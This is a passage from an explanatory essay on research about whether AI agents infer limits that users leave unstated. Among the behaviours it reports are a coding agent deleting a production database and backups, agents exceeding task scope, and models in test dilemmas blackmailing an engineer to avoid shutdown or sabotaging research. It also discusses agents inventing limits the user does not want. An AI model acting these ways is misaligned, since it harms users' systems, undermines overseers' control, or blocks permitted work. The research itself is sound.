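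| Version | Complete | Compliant | Successful | Asked a question | Estimated gain in success from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete request | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 | 6.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 | 24.1 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 | 6.6 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 | 9.6 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 | 3.1 |
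| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

When the request left out the constraints, agents finished the work slightly more often than with the complete request, but every finished run broke at least one constraint. A missing goal usually stopped the work, and agents asked about it in nearly a third of runs. They asked about missing constraints, which didn't stop the work, in only about one run in 20.

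The gain from asking is an estimate because nobody answered the agents' questions. *AM-Bench* replaces the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the complete version of the task. With constraints missing, agents asked in 4.9% of runs, and the average success on the matching complete tasks was 64.8%, so the gain is about 3.2 points (0.049 × 0.648). It is small mainly because the agents rarely asked. The estimate is generous, since it assumes the user would reveal every missing constraint and ignores any violation the agent committed before asking.

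How often the models asked questions depended heavily on the harness. When constraints were missing, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 25.7% of runs in one harness and in none in another. A developer might therefore get more questions from the same model by changing the harness, without retraining the model.

The omitted constraints were often close to impossible to infer. The fall in compliance from 98.7% to 4.7% therefore tells us less than it seems to about whether agents can infer constraints. In one task, the agent has to find three times for a meeting with a customer and draft an invitation. The complete request forbids opening protected profiles and "validation packets", and the description of the tool that opens the packet warns that the tool exposes protected credentials and isn't needed.

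The version with missing constraints removes both the ban and the warning. The tool now offers "the complete validation packet for this task", and the request is to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opens the packet is more or less following the request. A careful human assistant might well do the same and find out about the credentials only after opening it.

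This is probably not limited to one task, because the instructions for creating these versions called for weaker tool descriptions and allowed such invitations. The 4.7% is therefore weak evidence about whether agents can infer a constraint from available clues. It is also unclear whether all the omitted limits were unwritten constraints, since someone who wrote that request and then complained about the packet would themselves have encouraged the agent to look.

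The versions with ambiguous constraints are somewhat fairer. In the scheduling task, the request still bans retrieving clearly secret material, but the tool descriptions present the packet as part of completing the submission. An even fairer test would remove the ban from the request and leave the warning on the tool. The agent would then have to decide for itself whether arranging a meeting justified opening someone's credentials.

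The results are better evidence that stating a limit can work. One model and harness pairing had access to both kinds of restricted tool in 33 of the tasks. It exposed protected data in none of 99 runs when the request was complete, 56 of 99 when the constraints were ambiguous, and 98 of 99 when they were missing. But these limits were easy to keep because the agents never needed the forbidden tools.

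### Clues on a simulated phone

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's *Implicit Intelligence* (February 2026) tested agents in 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone, designed so that the agents could discover what the user wanted. Claude Opus 4.5 acted as the phone, following written rules for how each app and setting should respond. The agent received a short request and could inspect the phone before changing anything, but it could not ask the user questions.

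In one scenario, the user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague by sharing the colleague's AirPods, one earbud each. Connecting them is not enough, because each earbud plays only one stereo channel and the balance is set far to the right. The agent should switch to mono sound, centre the balance and restart the podcast, which pauses when the sound mode changes. In the example run in the paper's appendix, the agent took all these steps.

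To pass a scenario, an agent had to meet every criterion for it. The best of the 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of scenarios and met an average of 72.7% of the criteria per scenario. In the AirPods scenario, the user left a helpful step unsaid, rather than a limit on what the agent may do. Unwritten constraints are more common in the 56 scenarios about irreversible harm and the 46 about privacy, but the best scores there were similar, at 50.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 on irreversible harm and 47.8% for GPT-5.2-pro on privacy.

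The way Sirdeshmukh and Wetter chose the scenarios lowers all these scores. They kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed it completely. Suppose five models each pass 90% of the candidate scenarios and fail independently. All five would pass 59% of the candidates (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), and these would be discarded. On the remaining 41%, each model's pass rate would be only about 76%. Earlier, an automated process also revised scenarios to make a model fail, which would push the scores down further.

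The best score therefore does not mean that agents miss something in half of all ordinary requests. One advantage of the selection is that at least one leading model had passed each remaining scenario, so the clues were good enough for an agent to succeed.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partial failures in which the agent could have found the information it needed. Some agents acted without checking things such as the calendar or accessibility settings. Others turned on the main feature but missed a related setting, or changed a setting without considering whether the user would want it changed back.

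An agent may have learned that people dislike missing urgent calls during an appointment, but if it never opens the calendar, it lacks the fact that would make this knowledge relevant, much like the shop owner who didn't know that the timed-out payments had gone through. Extended reasoning can't supply the missing fact, which may be why it raised the pass rates of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 by only about 1.5 percentage points and did not improve the other models.

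All 16 models date from 2025. Newer ones may do better, but scores did not rise steadily from version to version among those tested. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of scenarios, GPT-5.1 passed 20.5%, and GPT-5.2 passed 33.7%. *AM-Bench* tested five more recent models on different tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate with complete requests, but its average across the incomplete ones ranked fourth. A model's general ability is evidently a poor guide to how well it handles what a user leaves out.

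### Guessing instead of asking

Agents that manage live computer systems can do serious harm when they miss an unstated limit. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested such agents on 69 kinds of task, each based on a documented incident, security flaw or property of a tool. In one case they cite, an agent working on a company's test system reportedly deleted the company's production database and backups. The user had meant the work to stay within the test system, but nothing in the instruction enforced that limit.

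Ji and colleagues wrote 32 versions of each request, for a total of 2,208. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared one. Five model-harness combinations carried out the tasks without asking permission for each step. The models included smaller ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so the exact rates may not apply to the strongest agents.

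When an agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the combination. Across all runs, including those in which the agent held back, the range was 27.0% to 46.3%. How precisely the request identified the target mattered most. When agents acted, 67.9% of runs were safe if the request named the exact target, compared with 8.6% if it used the vaguest wording, such as "the old one". A human engineer could not infer which old one the user meant either, but would probably ask.

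Agents were almost as likely to act when the request placed the job on a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it placed it on a contained one (65.5%). This is worrying, since people usually expect a helper to take more care when a mistake would affect other people. However, the test was not very strong, because only the wording of the request changed. The simulated system stayed the same, so an agent that judged the risk by inspecting the system had little reason to behave differently.

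The type of system mattered much more. Agents exceeded the necessary scope in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs on tasks such as managing project issues and software dependencies. They did so in 59.8% and 77.2% of runs on tasks that involved controlling live traffic or shared infrastructure. A change to a shared alert or routing rule affects more than the item the user named, so agents can more easily break an unwritten limit on side effects.

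Agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but hardly more as the possible damage grew. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target raises an obvious question, such as "Which branch?", whereas danger alone does not. Agents in *AM-Bench* asked often about missing goals and seldom about missing constraints, which fits this explanation. If agents mainly ask when they can't see how to continue, they will rarely ask about unwritten constraints, because they can see how to continue without knowing them.

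When a gap does block the work, asking can help a lot. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from long tasks to make 285 incomplete versions, and let agents question a simulated user. On a set of tasks involving many online tools, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% of the incomplete versions within three attempts without the user and 78% with the user's help. The first figure is low partly because the researchers deliberately included many versions that agents had failed in trials, but the improvement still shows that agents could ask for at least some of what they needed.

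The constraints in *LHAW* are mostly thresholds and filters. An agent told to list the "top customers" can see that it needs to know whether "top" means the most revenue or the most orders, but an instruction to free up disk space gives no similar sign that some files are off limits. The benefit of asking about thresholds may therefore not extend to prohibitions.

Fewer studies examine what real users leave out than what experimenters remove. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a *deep research agent*, which searches for sources and writes a long report with citations. They compared the researchers' first questions with the final questions they asked after seeing an answer. The final question added information in 176 cases. Of the first questions in these cases, 45% lacked limits of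 scope, such as a place or period, 37% lacked precise terminology, and 33% lacked preferences about the answer.

Some of these additions may be changes of mind, because reading a report can narrow a person's interests. Three researchers are also a small sample. But people actually made these omissions, and few involve anything shocking or strange. Many unwritten limits are details the user hadn't yet realised would matter.

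Wen and colleagues then removed similar details from existing test questions and gave the incomplete questions to three agents. The agents' reports covered less of what the complete questions asked for, but the accuracy of their citations did not fall significantly. A user who checks the citations could therefore find them all accurate and still have a report about the wrong population or period.

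The agents usually showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. Their search terms drew less on the user's question and more on words found in neither the question nor the documents they had retrieved. Wen and colleagues interpret this as greater reliance on expectations learned in training. The same kind of knowledge could lead a household agent to keep a candle away from curtains. This knowledge helps when the user wants what most people want, but it can't supply a missing detail such as "during the COVID-19 pandemic" in a question about medicine deliveries.

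### Training on reasons

If models know many limits but fail to apply them, different training might help. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this with older Claude models in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and it has the chance to blackmail him. In the others, models can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

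Kutasov and colleagues attribute the earlier models' misbehaviour largely to gaps in their safety training. Nearly all of that training used conversations in which the model had no tools, and good behaviour there did not reliably carry over to agents that could act. They also think that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on how its original training text suggests an AI would behave, and that text includes science fiction about treacherous AIs. So although a model can learn limits from human writing, it can also learn from the many stories there about breaking them.

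Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave in dilemmas much like those in the tests. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then used examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values, and the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant did the right thing in both sets, so the difference came from the quality of the responses, and probably from the reasons in them.

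Training on advice needed much less data. In these examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant helps them think it through, so the model itself is never in the dilemma. Advice examples totalling three million tokens (short pieces of text) reduced misbehaviour about as much as 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the tests. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour.

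Learning the reasons behind rules could plausibly let a model infer unstated limits, because a reason covers cases that nobody has listed. A model that has learned only not to put tacks through passports might put them through a birth certificate, whereas knowing why people protect passports would give it grounds to protect both. Guide words had the same advantage over lists of past accidents, except that here the solver generalises instead of the author.

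However, the experiments do not test this directly. Blackmail is a serious wrong, and the models often recognised the ethical problem before going ahead, whereas an agent that deletes a colleague's file may never have noticed that anything was at stake. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover only certain scenarios, and they don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards.

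In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jack Lindsey gives a less encouraging account of such training. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the account by Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that training on dilemmas like the tests improved the test scores without improving results on a separate audit. They present training on reasons as an exception to a common problem, but it is still unknown whether the exception extends to cases like the disk space and candle examples.

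### Limits the author does not want

A model can also infer a limit that the author would gladly drop. *AM-Bench* would hardly detect this mistake because its forbidden tools are never necessary. An agent that avoided every unfamiliar tool would satisfy all the constraints and could still complete the tasks. A balanced test would pair each request with a similar one in which the same action looks risky but the author welcomes it.

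A model that infers unwritten constraints could easily raise more mistaken objections than justified ones, because most of the actions an agent considers are harmless. If 100 of 10,000 proposed actions would break an unwritten constraint, a model that objects to 95% of these and 5% of the harmless ones will raise 95 justified objections and 495 mistaken ones. About five in six of its objections will be wrong, even though it judges 95% of the actions correctly.

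People who receive too many objections may stop reading them. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests. This suggests that most of the interruptions prevented nothing. It doesn't show that 93% of the actions were acceptable, because some of the approvals were probably careless.

Models strike this balance differently. In the tests by Pu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 asked the user a question in 97% of its runs on the online-tool tasks. Across all the tests, another model judged that GPT-5.2 had asked too much in 38% of the runs with questions. The same judge found that Gemini 3 Flash had asked too much in only 8%, but too little in 31%.

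Instructions can change how often a model asks questions. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one condition that the user was sitting beside it, waiting to answer questions, and in another that the user was very busy and should rarely be disturbed. Across 300 runs, it asked 266 questions in the first condition and 124 in the second. Being able to ask raised its average score for partial progress by 25.6 percentage points with the attentive user and by 16.7 with the busy one. With the busy user, it therefore got about two-thirds of the benefit from fewer than half as many questions.

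Users can more easily correct an agent that asks an unnecessary question than one that silently adopts a limit, because the question shows them the agent's concern. Duncker's boxes were made of cardboard, and safety advice is to stand candles on something that doesn't burn. A model that has learned this advice has a good reason to reject the candle problem's famous solution of standing the candle on a box. If it puts up a wall bracket without comment, the householder won't know that it considered the box. It could instead suggest the box and mention the fire risk, so that the householder can decide.
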